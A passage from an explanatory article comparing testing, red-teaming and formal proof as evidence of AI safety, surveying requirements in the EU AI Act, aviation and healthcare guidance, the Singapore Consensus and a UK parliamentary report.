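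If the charity switches to a new model, the proof about the mail program still holds, but the sample and the red-team results apply only to the old system. Zhou suggests turning some of the successful attacks into permanent tests, which the team can at least rerun on every new version.

### What rules and standards require

Current rules rely mainly on testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, lists red-teaming as an evaluation method. Neither requires a mathematical proof that a model is safe.

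Proof has a larger role in aviation. A 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. Applicants can use formal methods alongside testing to provide some of this evidence.

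In healthcare, Zhou finds that official guidance describes what developers must demonstrate but not how to test a language model. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, includes resistance to attack and assurance while a system is running among its ten principles for managing AI agents, but it is a research consensus, not a regulation. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps in the country's approach to AI.

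Some supporters of formal methods want stricter rules. *Provably Safe AI* proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling medicines. But drug regulators get their figures from clinical trials, so a law modelled on drug regulation could accept statistical evidence as well as proofs.
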